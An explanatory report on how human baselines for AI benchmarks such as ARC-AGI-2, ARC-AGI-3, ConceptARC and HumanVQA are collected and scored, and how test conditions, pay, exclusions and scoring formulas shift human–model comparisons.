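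The LessWrong post suggests that many people failed on tasks that others solved because some tasks may have several valid answers or need a lucky idea. The ambiguity explanation looks weaker now that GPT-6.2 Astra has scored 95.8%, since the post's author predicted that no system would ever score above 95%. A model could reach that score on ambiguous tasks by learning the designers' preferences from the training tasks, but it's more likely that nearly all the tasks have an answer that a good enough solver can find.

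### Pay and effort

The average for crowd workers depends partly on how hard they tried. H-ARC paid workers $10 for taking part, and another $1 if they had solved one randomly chosen task and adequately described its rule. Each worker had five tasks, so solving one more raised the expected bonus by about 20 cents. LeGris and colleagues say their averages show "how a paid Internet worker from Amazon Mechanical Turk will typically do" at that rate of pay, and that paying only for correct answers might have given different results.

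The 16.7% of evaluation participants who solved nothing may have found the tasks too hard, or they may have made no effort and just taken the $10. Excluding all of them would raise the average from 64% to at most about 77%. But we can't tell from the scores alone who tried, so excluding everyone with a zero would also exclude people who tried hard and failed.

The San Diego visitors had much more to gain. They solved about 16 test inputs per session, worth up to $80 on top of the fee for coming. But the LessWrong post points out that participants had 90 minutes rather than a fixed number of tasks, so they could earn more by skipping the hard ones. A typical attempt took 2.3 minutes and succeeded 62% of the time, which earned about $1.35 a minute on single-input tasks. Spending ten minutes on a hard task with a 50% chance of success would earn an average of only 25 cents a minute.

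Chollet and colleagues counted viewing a task for more than five seconds as an attempt. A participant who looked at a task for ten seconds and moved on therefore lowered the average as much as one who worked on it for ten minutes and failed. Most participants went through the tasks in order, as instructed, so it isn't clear how often people skipped. Where they did, the average understates what they could have done with more time or a different payment scheme.

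Ahn and colleagues tested two groups on the same 75 ARC training tasks, with three attempts per task. Forty people recruited through a university job board, who received $30 and worked under supervision on a video call, averaged about 90%. The 220 Mechanical Turk workers, who received $5 plus 10 to 20 cents per correct answer, averaged about 80%. Motivation may explain the ten-point gap, but so may differences in recruitment and interface. The supervised group could see the demonstrations while drawing, whereas the Mechanical Turk workers had to switch between two screens.

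Ahn and colleagues also excluded 13 workers who had solved ten tasks or fewer, which raised the online average. Including them would have reduced it to about 76%, assuming they had gone through all 75 tasks. None of these studies varied pay while keeping the people and the puzzles the same, so we don't know how much motivation affects scores.

### Whom the sample should represent

None of these groups is a random sample of humanity, or even of American adults. H-ARC's workers were 18 to 77 years old and averaged about 40, but they all did paid tasks online. Ahn and colleagues accepted only people aged 18 to 35, and 61% of their online workers had at least a bachelor's degree. The ARC-AGI-2 participants could spare 90 minutes and were willing to travel for a test. ARC Prize reports that only 70% of those who registered turned up.

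It's hard to say how much this matters. Chollet and colleagues found no clear, statistically significant relationship between performance and anything participants reported about themselves, including occupation, programming skill and mathematical background. They take this as a sign that the tasks measure general problem-solving. If they're right, a sample with too many programmers would give about the same average as any other. But people are often poor judges of their own skill at puzzles, and the lack of a significant relationship doesn't prove there is none.

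The two people who took the hidden ARC-AGI-1 tasks scored over 30 points higher than the average crowd worker did on the public evaluation tasks, which are generally thought to be easier. *ARC Prize 2025* doesn't describe these two people, but they clearly weren't typical.

The right sample depends on the claim. A single expert can show that a puzzle is solvable, but researchers should test ordinary people to show that it requires no special knowledge. The San Diego study was well designed in this respect. A claim about the typical adult needs a broad sample, ideally one chosen to match the population. A company that wants to know whether a model can replace its analysts should test those analysts on their own work rather than on coloured-grid puzzles.

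### Which figure answers which question

Solvability scores are the right evidence that a benchmark is fair, but designers could make them more useful by publishing the number of successes and attempts for each task. A task that nine of ten people solved is very different from one that two of ten solved.

Either the average or the median score can stand for a typical person. The average is sensitive to participants who give up. In the example with five people, if the lowest scorer had scored 0% instead of 20%, the average would have dropped to 56%, but the median would still be 70%. How low such people score doesn't affect the median as long as they are a minority, which helps if they weren't trying but distorts the comparison if they were. In most of H-ARC, each person did only five tasks, so individual scores come in steps of 20 points and a median would be crude.

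Researchers need each person's score on a long test to find out what share of people a model outscores. Ahn and colleagues gave each participant 75 tasks, which is much better for this purpose than H-ARC's five. H-ARC's design is better for estimating the difficulty of each task, since it spreads many people over many tasks. ARC-AGI-2 is in between, with about 33 test inputs per participant, but participants didn't all see the same ones.

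The best individual score is the natural comparison for claims that a model exceeds all human ability. As far as the public record shows, no such score exists for ARC-AGI-2's hidden tasks, but it wouldn't be hard to get. People took 2.7 minutes per completed task on average, so one person could attempt all 120 semi-private tasks in about five and a half hours. ARC Prize reported that human testing cost $17 per task, so testing one person on the full set would cost about $2,000. Testing a few dozen people would give a distribution of scores as well as a best score.

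If the human score combines the successes of many people, a fair comparison combines the successes of many models too. Chollet and colleagues report that the best program in the 2020 ARC competition solved 20% of the hidden tasks, while all the entries together solved 49%. H-ARC's participants collectively solved 98.8% of the public tasks, which is far ahead of either figure, but comparing their score with the best program alone would make the gap look about 29 points larger.

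When AI reached "human level" on ARC-AGI-2 also depends on which human figure is used. GPT-5.2 scored 52.9%, which matches the LessWrong post's estimate for the average person but is below every average that ARC Prize has published. Gemini Deep Think's 85% is above all of those averages, including the 75% average by task. GPT-6.2 Astra's 95.8% is below the panel's 100%, and it's unknown whether it's above the best person's score.

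## How test conditions change the human score

Even with the same people and puzzles, the human score depends on how researchers run the test. People tested in a 2023 study by Moskvichev and colleagues scored 91% overall on ConceptARC when allowed three attempts at each test input, but 73% when only the first attempt counted. *Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V On Abstraction and Reasoning Tasks* (Mitchell, Palmarini and Moskvichev, 2023) reports the 91% score. Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) got the 73% score from the study's unpublished data, and report it in *Do AI Models Perform Human-Like Abstract Reasoning Across Modalities?*, an earlier version of their paper on performance and competence.

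OpenAI's reasoning model o3, released in April 2025, did better or worse than people depending on which human score is used. Given the tasks as text, at medium reasoning effort and with one attempt per test input, o3 scored 77.1%. That is four points above the human score of 73% and 14 points below the human score of 91%. The comparison with 91% is unfair to o3, because people had three attempts and it had one.

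It would also be fair to give people and models three attempts each, and other results from Beger and colleagues allow a rough estimate of how o3 would do. They ran o3 three times on 48 of the 480 test inputs, and 107 of the 144 runs (74.3%) were correct. On 39 inputs, o3 was either right all three times or wrong all three times, so it was right once or twice on the other nine. Those nine inputs account for 9 to 18 of the correct answers. The remaining correct answers come from inputs that o3 solved all three times, so their number must be a multiple of three, which means there were 30 to 32 such inputs. Including the nine mixed inputs, o3 solved 39 to 41 of the 48 at least once, or 81% to 85%.

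| Attempts allowed | People | o3, from text | Human–model gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 73% | 77% | −4 points |
| Three | 91% | 81–85% (estimate) | 6 to 10 points |

Whether people or o3 score higher seems to depend on the number of attempts allowed, even when both get the same number. The estimate for o3 comes from a tenth of the benchmark, and its three runs were independent, whereas participants who tried again knew that their previous answer was wrong. Telling o3 when its answer was wrong might have improved its score too.

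People may gain more from extra attempts because many of their errors are slips. Moskvichev and colleagues found obvious careless mistakes, such as an output grid that was one row or column off, and "near misses" by people who had clearly understood the concept. The 73% is people's score on the first of three attempts. They would probably have scored higher if they had been allowed only one, because they would have had more reason to check each grid before submitting it. That could have been enough to close o3's four-point lead.

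### Whether attempts explain all 18 points

An 18-point difference is about what allowing three attempts instead of one should produce. When LeGris and colleagues tested crowd workers on ARC-AGI-1, scores rose by about 16 points between the first and third attempts.

The two ConceptARC scores may not cover the same people. The 2023 sample had 204 participants from Mechanical Turk and 211 from Prolific, but Beger and colleagues describe the people in their data as Prolific participants. If they left out the Mechanical Turk workers, the change of sample could have increased or reduced the 18-point difference.

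The human data in the later version of Beger and colleagues' paper probably include many of the Mechanical Turk workers as well as the Prolific group. Most participants saw 17 test inputs, of which two were for practice and three were very easy checks, so each contributed about 12 answers to the benchmark score. The Prolific group could therefore have given about 2,500 answers. Participants wrote a rule only when they had solved the puzzle, and Beger and colleagues analysed 2,456 of these rules after excluding the roughly 19% that couldn't be classified. That implies about 3,000 correct answers, more than the whole Prolific group could have given. If many of the Mechanical Turk workers were included, the number of attempts allowed is the most likely explanation for most of the difference in scores. Publishing one-attempt and three-attempt scores for the same participants would settle the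 question.

The scores for individual concepts also fit this explanation. Allowing one attempt instead of three lowered the human score on "count" from 88% to 61%, but on "clean up" only from 97% to 89%. Counting tasks often have a small answer, such as a single row of cells, where extra guesses help most. A "clean up" task requires the solver to reproduce most of a large grid, so a vague idea of the rule is of little use.

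Whether people are scored on one attempt or three also changes how they compare with o3 on individual concepts. With text input and the ability to write and run Python code, o3 beat people's one-attempt scores on at least ten of the 16 concepts. It didn't beat their three-attempt score on any concept, though it tied on "above and below".

### Leaving people out

The 91% also depends on which participants Moskvichev and colleagues counted. They recruited 482 people and kept 415, excluding 55 who gave empty or nonsensical explanations of their solutions, such as "Nice", and 12 who failed at least two of the very easy tasks.

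Excluding them was reasonable because pretending to fail was the quickest way through the study and most participants received a flat $10 for finishing. The group found that people tended to follow the instructions on either every task or none. The study excluded 63 of the 267 people recruited through Mechanical Turk (24%), compared with 4 of the 215 recruited through Prolific (2%).

Exclusions can still make a human score look better than it should, because a person who finds the puzzles too hard may also stop trying. The worst case is easy to calculate. If all 67 had failed every puzzle, the average would have been

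0.91 × 415 / 482 ≈ 0.78.

Excluding the 67 participants raised the score by at most 13 points, and the true effect was almost certainly smaller. Participants had to explain a solution only after getting the puzzle right, so the 55 excluded for bad explanations must each have solved at least one. Mitchell and colleagues also report that all 482 recruits together solved 95% of the very easy tasks. Even if the 415 who were kept solved all of theirs, the other 67 must have solved about 64% for the average to reach 95%. They probably did worse on the real puzzles, but there is no reason to think they scored zero. If they solved half as many as everyone else, including them would lower the score to about 85%.

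Beger and colleagues marked a model's missing or badly formatted answers as wrong, following ARC Prize's practice, but excluded people who submitted rubbish throughout from the human average. Either policy is defensible. A company that wants to know how often a model will give it a usable answer should count the failures, but a researcher comparing what people and models can do should treat both alike, or at least publish the human score with and without exclusions.

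### A controlled experiment on pictures

Kang, Wang and colleagues (2026) designed the experiment in *HumanVQA* to compare test conditions, unlike the study reanalysed for the ConceptARC figures. They took 960 items from ten benchmarks of visual question answering, in which the solver answers a question about a picture, and reduced each item to two possible answers. 153 people completed 35,136 trials.

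In the experiment, participants saw the picture either for 80 milliseconds, usually too short for them to move their eyes, or for as long as they wanted. They saw the question either before or after the picture. Each participant worked under all four combinations, and every item appeared in all of them.

| Picture shown | Question first shown | Human accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 80 milliseconds | After the picture | 66.9% |
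| 80 milliseconds | Before the picture | 68.7% |
| As long as wanted | After the picture | 75.8% |
| As long as wanted | Before the picture | 81.0% |

These scores come from the 100 people who took the main test online. Guessing would give 50%, so a 14-point range is large. On one of the ten benchmarks, scores differed by 24 points between the hardest and easiest conditions. Knowing the question in advance added about five points when people could look for as long as they liked, but less than two when they got only a glimpse, presumably because they had no time to search for the relevant detail.

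Kang and colleagues tested 20 models on the same items. Thirteen scored higher than people who only glimpsed each picture and saw the question afterwards, but just six scored higher than people who knew the question and had unlimited time. Whether the other seven were "better than human" therefore depended on the conditions under which people were tested. The best model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, scored 93.5% and beat people by at least 12 points in every condition.

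The number of possible answers affected human accuracy more than the viewing conditions did. The group recruited more people to answer 192 items from benchmarks with up to five options, this time with the original options restored. Accuracy fell by 16 to 21 points, depending on the viewing condition.

Most of this fall probably reflects fewer lucky guesses. Suppose that a person knows the answer to a fraction *k* of the items and guesses on the rest. With two options, they score

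*k* + (1 − *k*) / 2.

In the easiest condition, with two options, people scored 73.6% on these items, which gives a *k* (the share answered without guessing) of about 47%. With four options, the same *k* would give a score of 0.47 + 0.53 × 0.25 ≈ 60%. The measured score was 57.8%, so the extra options did little beyond making guesses less likely to succeed. Models lost 18 to 26 points, so comparing people given two options with models given the original options would have been badly wrong. The gap between people and models changes much less when both get the same options.

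Many of these items test whether the solver can spot a detail in a photograph, and ARC grids aren't shown for only 80 milliseconds, so the 14 points can't be used to correct the human score on ConceptARC. The guessing formula, however, applies to any multiple-choice puzzle. On Unicode Analogies, for example, people scored 55.5% with four candidate answers. The formula implies that they knew the answer about 41% of the time and would have scored about 70% with only two candidates.

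The method would also work for grid puzzles. Researchers could randomly assign people to solve the same puzzles with one attempt or three, or with the demonstrations next to the drawing area or on a separate screen. None of the ARC studies described so far did this, so it's hard to tell how much of a difference between two studies' scores comes from the people and how much from the test.

### What to match

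The simplest rule for a fair comparison is to give people and models the same items under the same conditions. ARC Prize tried to do this for ARC-AGI-3. According to its *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, people and models received the same introductory instructions and list of available actions, and neither group was told they were taking an ARC test.

But identical information can be much easier to use in one form than in another. In the ConceptARC study, people saw coloured grids. Models usually get the same grids as rows of digits, with each digit standing for a colour. Beger and colleagues tested o3 both ways, with and without the ability to write and run Python code:

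| o3 at medium effort, one attempt | Without Python | With Python |
|---|---|---|
| Grids as text | 77.1% | 75.6% |
| Grids as images | 5.6% | 29.2% |

People outscore o3 by 67 points when it has to work from images without tools, as they did, instead of trailing it by four. The earlier GPT-4 also did worse with images. On ConceptARC's very easy tasks, Mitchell and colleagues found that the text version scored 69% and the version that accepted images scored at most 25%, compared with 95% for people.

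Images are a fair test of the claim that a model can do what people do when they look at a puzzle. They are a poor test of whether it can work out a rule, because o3 often misread the grid before it could reason about it. It struggled to recognise even the grid's dimensions, and Python helped because it let the model recover them with image-processing software. For a claim about reasoning, it makes more sense to give each solver a format it can read reliably, which means pictures for people and text for o3.

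A drawback is that digits may also make some rules easier to find, such as those that compare colour codes. Researchers could measure this effect by giving people the digits, but Beger and colleagues say that nobody has tried it on these tasks. Until someone does, the best practice is to report both model scores and say which one is compared with the human score.

Time is harder to match because people and computers work at different speeds. ConceptARC participants spent about 45 minutes on some 17 test inputs, or a little over two and a half minutes each. The closest equivalent for a model is how much reasoning it may do before answering. On text, o3 scored 68.3% at low effort, about five points below people's one-attempt score, and four points above that score at medium effort. Beger and colleagues didn't test high effort because of the cost, so neither figure shows o3's best performance.

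The human score doesn't show the best people can do. Participants had no special reason to spend ten minutes on a puzzle for a flat fee, and *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* points out that those in the ARC-AGI-2 sessions could earn more by moving on. To compare the limits of people and models, a researcher should increase the model's reasoning and the people's time and pay until the scores stop rising. To compare typical performance, ordinary settings are enough for both if the researcher reports them.

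Human participants had practice before the test, but GPT-4 at first did not. People began with two simple training tasks, on which they had unlimited attempts, while GPT-4 was given a brief prompt without a solved example. When Mitchell and colleagues gave it fuller instructions and one solved example, its score rose from at most 25% to 33%. This was still far below people's 91%, but about eight points of the original gap came from the poor introduction to the task. A solved example didn't help the image version of GPT-4, which sometimes copied details from the example into its answers and solved one more of the 48 very easy tasks without it.

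Participants worked through a series of puzzles, so they could also learn from one to the next. Beger and colleagues cleared the models' memory before every task. This prevented one answer from contaminating another, but it also prevented the models from learning from earlier puzzles.

Finally, models can lose points for formatting errors that people have no way to make. People coloured in a grid on the screen, but models had to type theirs in a set format, and Beger and colleagues counted an otherwise correct grid as wrong if, for example, it had brackets around the rows. When they accepted such grids, the score of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 rose from 60.2% to 72.5%, which closed nearly all of its gap with people, who scored 73%. The score of o3 at medium effort did not change, so the effect on a given model is hard to predict without looking at its answers.

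### What papers disclose

Readers can correct for differences like these only if papers describe them, and most don't. Kang and colleagues checked 101 reports that introduced visual question answering benchmarks, and 52 had no human baseline. Of the 49 with a baseline, 28 didn't give the number of participants, only one stated a time limit, and only one gave the screen resolution.

Kang and colleagues call this a gap in documentation, since the original studies may have been well run. But the missing details make surprising results hard to explain. On V\*, a benchmark that requires finding small details in large images, the published human score is 98.95%, while the best average in their experiment was 60.6%. Their participants saw the images at a fixed size and couldn't zoom in, which may account for much of the difference. The experiment also used a sample of 96 items with two options each,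 so the figures aren't strictly comparable, although fewer options should have made this version easier. On Winoground, which tests the ability to match captions to images, the published score of 89.5% was within about two points of their best condition.

Some researchers have proposed standards for what to report. Wei and colleagues presented a review of human baselines and a reporting checklist in 2025, and McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, rely on it heavily. STREAM is a reporting standard for tests of whether AI models could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. It covers the documents that companies publish about new models, but its requirements for human baselines would suit a puzzle benchmark just as well. A report should include:

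- the number of participants, their qualifications and how the researchers recruited them;
- their scores, the statistical uncertainty, and any differences between the human test and the AI test;
- how much time they had and how much they used, which resources they could consult, and what motivated them to do well.

McCaslin and colleagues allow a company to leave out the human baseline if collecting one would be infeasible or uninformative, but the company has to explain why and offer another way to interpret the model's score. They also compare human testing with the effort to get the best performance from a model. If the people tested lack time, tools or motivation, comparing their scores with the model's exaggerates the model's danger in a safety test and its progress on a puzzle benchmark.

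STREAM grades only the reporting, so a badly run human study could meet every requirement, but disclosure makes mismatches much easier to catch. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applied the standard to reports from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. OpenAI had used a version of a virology test with one correct choice per question, on which o3 and the older o1 both scored 59%. The test's designers recommend a harder version, in which the solver has to identify all the correct choices. On that version, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%, a nine-point improvement that the easier format did not show.

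Google DeepMind's report gave no human scores, so Reed and colleagues, in a paper about transparent reporting, added some to its chart to show how useful they would be. For the virology test, the only human scores came from the harder version and the model's scores came from the easier one, so the comparison favours the model. Reed and colleagues disclose this in a note under the chart, without which the human–model gap would be misleading.

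### When a cheap check is enough

A benchmark designer could object that all this is excessive if the human test only has to show that the puzzles are solvable, since a few colleagues could show that in an afternoon. Kang and colleagues accept that the published scores they couldn't reproduce were meant to show only that the puzzles are solvable.

The objection is right about solvability. Generous conditions are preferable for showing that a puzzle can be solved, because a person who solves it on the third attempt after 20 minutes has still solved it. Under strict conditions, a failure may reflect the conditions and not the puzzle. In HumanVQA, 13 of 14 models that read the picture and question together solved one V\* item that no more than two of five people solved in any condition. The item was clearly solvable, but probably not at the size people saw it.

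Even in a quick check, the people and the model must have the same information. If colleagues solve every item by zooming in on the original images, but the model receives shrunken copies that have lost the crucial detail, their success doesn't show that the model's task is possible. Grid puzzles mostly avoid this problem because the digits that encode the grid contain everything in the picture, but puzzles made from drawings or photographs may not.

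A small check with colleagues doesn't give a human score that can be fairly compared with a model's. Five colleagues who had designed similar puzzles, worked without a time limit and discussed the hard ones might well score 98%, which would make a model at 90% appear to be below human level. A benchmark designer can prevent this by leaving the "human" row of the results table empty and reporting only how many people solved each item.

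## Scoring models by human action counts in ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 includes human data in its scoring formula, unlike most benchmarks, where removing the human results would leave model scores unchanged. A model's score on each level depends on how many actions it took compared with a person who played the same level, so the choice of that person affects every score on the leaderboard.

When ARC Prize previewed the first games in 2025, it gave "Intelligence is efficiency" as its reason for counting actions. A player who works out an unfamiliar game in 20 moves has learned more from each move than one who needs 200. Only moves in the game count, so a model can reason for any length of time between them without lowering its score.

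### The people behind the scale

ARC Prize tested 458 members of the public in 90-minute sessions in San Francisco. It paid them about $130 to attend, plus $5 for each game they finished. The technical paper, the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), instead reports 486 participants, who tried 414 candidate games. The benchmark has 135 games. ARC Prize dropped or revised any game that fewer than two people could finish.

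Only first attempts counted. Players could restart the level they were on, but they couldn't come back to a game later. Staff asked them to stop after 20 minutes and cut them off after 30. The median attempt took 7.4 minutes.

Participants earned the $5 bonus for finishing a game, however many moves they took. If they had been paid to save moves, they might have used fewer, which would have made the scale harder for models. ARC Prize also excluded the sessions of a few participants who rushed through the games and abandoned the difficult ones. It thought they had misunderstood the payment scheme, but skipping hard games was a sensible way to earn more, as in the ARC-AGI-2 sessions. Excluding these sessions probably raised the share of attempts that succeeded.

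### The formula

Let *h* be the human baseline for a level, measured in actions, and *a* the number of actions the model took. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology*, a completed level scores

min(1.15, (*h* / *a*)²)

and an unfinished level scores zero. If the human baseline is ten actions:

| Model's actions | (*h* / *a*)² | Level score |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.00 | 115% |
| 10 | 1.00 | 100% |
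| 20 | 0.25 | 25% |
| 100 | 0.01 | 1% |

(The technical paper applies the cap before squaring, which would allow 132%, but *OPINE-World* (2026) confirms that the official scorecards cap the squared figure.)

ARC Prize's documentation gives the example of a model that takes 100 actions on a level where the human baseline is 10, but this can't occur on the official leaderboard. To save money, ARC Prize stops a model once it has used five times as many actions as the human baseline on a level. The model in the example would be stopped after 50 actions and score zero on that level. A completed level therefore scores at least (1/5)², or 4%.

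Later levels carry more weight because the first level of each game is an easy introduction that a player can sometimes pass by luck. Each level's weight is its number, so in a five-level game the first level counts for 1/15 of the score and the last for 5/15. A game's score can't exceed the weighted share of levels completed, so a model that finishes only the first four of those levels gets at most 10/15, or 67%, however efficiently it played them. The total score is the average of the game scores.

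A model can score 100% without matching the human baseline on every level, because surplus points from one level can make up for a shortfall on another. ARC Prize's statement that 100% means the AI matched or beat the baseline on every level is therefore slightly too strong. A model that scores 115% on the first four levels of a five-level game needs only 70% on the last and hardest level to reach 100% overall, so it could take almost 20% more actions than the baseline there.

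### Which person sets the baseline

When ARC-AGI-3 launched in March 2026, the baseline was the action count of the second-best of ten first-time players, and no level could score more than 100%, as The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reported. In April, ARC Prize replaced the second-best player with the upper median and raised the cap to 115%. The upper median is the middle player when players are ranked by fewest actions. If there is an even number of players, it is whichever of the middle two used more actions. For example, if four people complete a level, the third-best sets the baseline.

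ARC Prize changed the baseline because one lucky run could set a standard that good play couldn't match. On at least one level, players had to make an early choice blindly, and that choice could put the minimum number of actions out of reach. ARC Prize raised the cap because a player could easily beat the baseline on nearly every level and still score below 100% because of one poor level.

According to ARC Prize, the two changes together raised scores by about half a percentage point, for both people and AI. The effect was bound to be small on the hardest levels, because when only two or three people complete a level, the second-best player is also the upper-median player. This is true of the last and most heavily weighted level in five of the 25 public games. Half a point still seems surprisingly little for people. If the second-best player needs ten actions and the median player needs 15,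 the median player's score on that level rises from 44% to 100%. But half a point is a large increase for a model that scored under 1%.

ARC Prize republished 15 games at the same time, and *Workspace Optimization* (2026) calculates that their combined human baseline rose by 11.3%. The baseline fell in two of those games, by 22% in total. Switching from the second-best player to the median player can't lower a baseline, so at least some of the games must have changed. Scores from before and after mid-April are therefore not strictly comparable.

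According to ARC Prize's documentation, the median also includes only players who completed the level. If ten people try a level, and five finish in 20, 30, 40, 60 and 90 actions while the other five never finish, the baseline is 40. A model that takes 80 actions scores 25%, although it did better than six of the ten people.

GPT-6 Astra beat what ARC Prize calls "the median tested human" on 96% of levels, but this figure understates the model's performance. The comparison was with the median person who finished, and on a hard level the median person tested may not have finished.

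### Solvable by people, but not by most of them

ARC Prize's main claim about people is that ARC-AGI-3 is "100% solvable by humans", because at least two people finished every game. It has also published results for the 25 public games, some of which are shown here:

| Game | Plays | Full solves | Solve rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| r11l | 10 | 10 | 100% |
| cd82 | 11 | 8 | 73% |
| tr87 | 12 | 6 | 50% |
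| lp85 | 54 | 15 | 28% |
| sp80 | 12 | 2 | 17% |
| bp35 | 14 | 2 | 14% |
| All 25 public games | 342 | 145 | 42% |

Both figures are correct, because the 100% measures solvability and the 42% is an average solve rate. One game, lp85, accounts for nearly a sixth of all plays, but giving every game equal weight only raises the solve rate to 45%. The public games are also meant to be easy, and according to the technical paper, the private games are significantly harder for both people and AI.

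A full solve is a demanding standard, though. Only two people finished all nine levels of bp35, but at least eight others completed six or more. A model that got that far would receive partial credit, so 42% isn't the human score on ARC Prize's metric either.

### What an average person would score

momom2, a pseudonymous forum user who read the whole technical paper, complains that it doesn't analyse the average human score. Their own estimate, which they read off the paper's charts with help from Claude, is somewhere between 40% and 80%.

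The published results allow a tighter upper limit on the average human score. ARC Prize lists how many levels each game's ten best players completed, and a game's score can't exceed the weighted share of completed levels. Players outside the top ten completed no more levels than the tenth-best player. If all ten finished the game, any other player who failed to finish it missed at least one level. Applying these limits to all 25 games gives an average weighted share of between 59% and 64%. The average score can't exceed that share and is probably well below it, because many people who complete a level take more actions than the baseline.

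*Tycho* (Lehmann, Aioanei and Vahdati, 2026) provides indirect evidence of how much lower. It ranks AI systems against 340 of the human plays, first by levels completed and then by actions. A system that scored 38.1% on the public games ranked at about the 40th percentile of human plays, and one that scored 43.9% ranked at about the 53rd. A median human play would therefore score roughly 43%. This estimate is approximate because two systems with the same rank can have different scores, and the released data don't show which plays came from the same person.

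The average person would probably score between 40% and 60% on the public games, and less on the private ones. Researchers could calculate an exact average by running ARC Prize's formula on the published replays.

### How the gap closed

Models improved on ARC-AGI-3 extremely quickly:

| Month in 2026 | Model | Set-up | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | Standard | 0.5% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | Standard | 62.7% |
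| September | GPT-6 Astra | Adapted to OpenAI's models | 99.9% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | Standard | 70.3% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | Adapted to OpenAI's models | 100% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | Standard | 79% |

Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest of the four models in the technical paper's launch results. The GPT-6.2 Astra scores come from the ARC Prize statement that Mowshowitz quotes, and the Claude Fable 5.2 score comes from another of his posts, *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026).

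The two set-ups differ mainly in what the model can remember. The standard one discards the model's private reasoning after each move and keeps only the notes it writes down. The adapted one keeps the reasoning and condenses the conversation when it gets too long. OpenAI had complained about the standard set-up in July in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), which reported the effect of these two features on an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. With both features on, GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels of the game cd82, where no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first.

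In September, ARC Prize began reporting scores for both set-ups. It argues that the standard set-up allows a fair comparison between companies' models, and that the adapted set-up shows what a model can do with the memory features its developer built. OpenAI's launch announcement for GPT-6 Astra gave only the higher of the two scores.

The set-up can matter more than the model. Han, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *VISTA*, started with the official score of GPT-5.6 Sol on the public games and changed one thing after another:

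| Set-up, with each row adding to the last | Score |
|---|---|
| Official version, with grids as text | 13% |
| Grids as images | 47% |
| More time and more actions | 52% |
| One continuous conversation | 66% |
| Written notes, with advice on using them | 70% |
| Every past image stored, with a tool to zoom in | 94% |
| Exact colour values for chosen pixels | 99% |

Switching from text to images raised the model's score, whereas it sharply lowered o3's score on ConceptARC. But with the full system in place, text did about as well as images, so the benefit of images depended on what else the model had. Han and colleagues also can't rule out that the public games were in the model's training data.

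People taking the human test saw pictures and remembered what they had done, but they had no scratch pad and no tool for reading colour values. The row with one continuous conversation, where GPT-5.6 Sol scored 66%, matches these conditions most closely. The average person cannot have scored that high on the same games, so GPT-5.6 Sol had probably passed the average person by the summer of 2026 when tested in roughly human conditions. On the standard set-up, Claude Opus 5 scored 41% on the public games, close to the estimate for a mid-range human playthrough.

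By November, the best scores on the standard set-up were clearly above what an average person would get, but still 21 to 30 points short of 100%. Scoring 100% means matching a composite of the median finishers on every level, which may be more than any one person could achieve.

Much smaller systems have also passed this point. Tufa Labs won ARC Prize's 2026 competition for ARC-AGI-3 with 72.56%, according to Faisal. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system built on an openly available model that scored 75.56% on the competition's public leaderboard. It ran on a single graphics card without internet access.

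### The critics' case

The launch announcement gave scores of 100% for people and less than 1% for AI, and momom2 calls this "basically p-hacking", arguing that ARC Prize chose its measures to guarantee a high human score and a low AI score. The two figures do measure different things, since the AI figure is an efficiency score on which most people would also get less than 100%.

But the gap in March was real. A completed level is worth at least 4% on the official leaderboard, so a model with a total score of 0.5% can have completed at most an eighth of the levels by weight. People completed about 60% of the public levels. The private games used for the models were harder, but hardly by enough to explain such a difference. A fairer headline would have been roughly "people 50%, AI under 1%".

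momom2 also objects that squaring punishes slow play for no good reason. ARC Prize answers that without squaring, a model that needed twice as many actions as a person would still get half marks, and the score would barely separate near-human play from wasteful trial and error. It borrowed the idea of combining success with efficiency from a standard measure in robot navigation.

Squaring can change which of two models scores higher. Suppose one model finishes all five levels of a game but takes twice as many actions as the human baseline on each, while another matches the baseline on the first three levels and then gets stuck. The first scores 25% and the second 40%. Without squaring, the first would win by 50% to 40%. If the aim is to find out whether a model can work out an unfamiliar game at all, the unsquared ranking seems better, since the first model solved the two hardest levels and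 the second didn't.

At the top of the scale, the cap hides how far a model exceeds the baseline. A model reaches the maximum score for a level by using about 7% fewer actions than the baseline, and using even fewer doesn't raise its score. In Lehmann and colleagues' system, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 both scored 100.00 on the public games, but GPT-5.6 Sol took 7,766 actions and Claude Opus 5 took 6,641. The human baselines add up to about 17,100. ARC Prize caps the score because a model might find a trick that finishes a 20-action level in two, and without a cap that level would dominate the score for the whole game. That is a good reason to limit the score, but ARC Prize could still publish action counts alongside it, as it did for GPT-6 Astra.

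The most consequential dispute was over set-ups. momom2 compared the ban on supporting software to forbidding a model to reason step by step on ARC-AGI-1. ARC Prize had evidence for its position. Software that researchers had tailored to a few of the games raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a version of one game but left it at 0% on another. Such software contains some of its designers' understanding of the games. The same objection doesn't apply to letting a model remember its earlier reasoning, because that helps with any long task and human players did it without being asked.

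ARC Prize found that leading models generally play about as efficiently as people once they understand how a game works. It had expected action counts to keep separating people from AI even after models learned to finish the games. The leading models' scores mostly depend on how many levels they complete, which a simple completion rate would have shown without any debate over exponents in the scoring.

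## How the choice of items changes the human–model gap

A human–model gap is an average over items, so designers can change it by keeping some items and dropping others. Unicode Analogies, for example, reports two gaps based on the same participants. People led the best model by 24.4 percentage points on the whole benchmark, and by 40.2 points on a "Challenge" version built from the half of the problem types where people had the largest lead.

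### People and models on Unicode Analogies

The 30 participants came from Prolific and all had graduate degrees. Before the test, they read short instructions and looked at some solved puzzles. They averaged 55.5%, while the best model of 2023, a neural network called MRNet, scored 31.1%. Guessing would score 25%.

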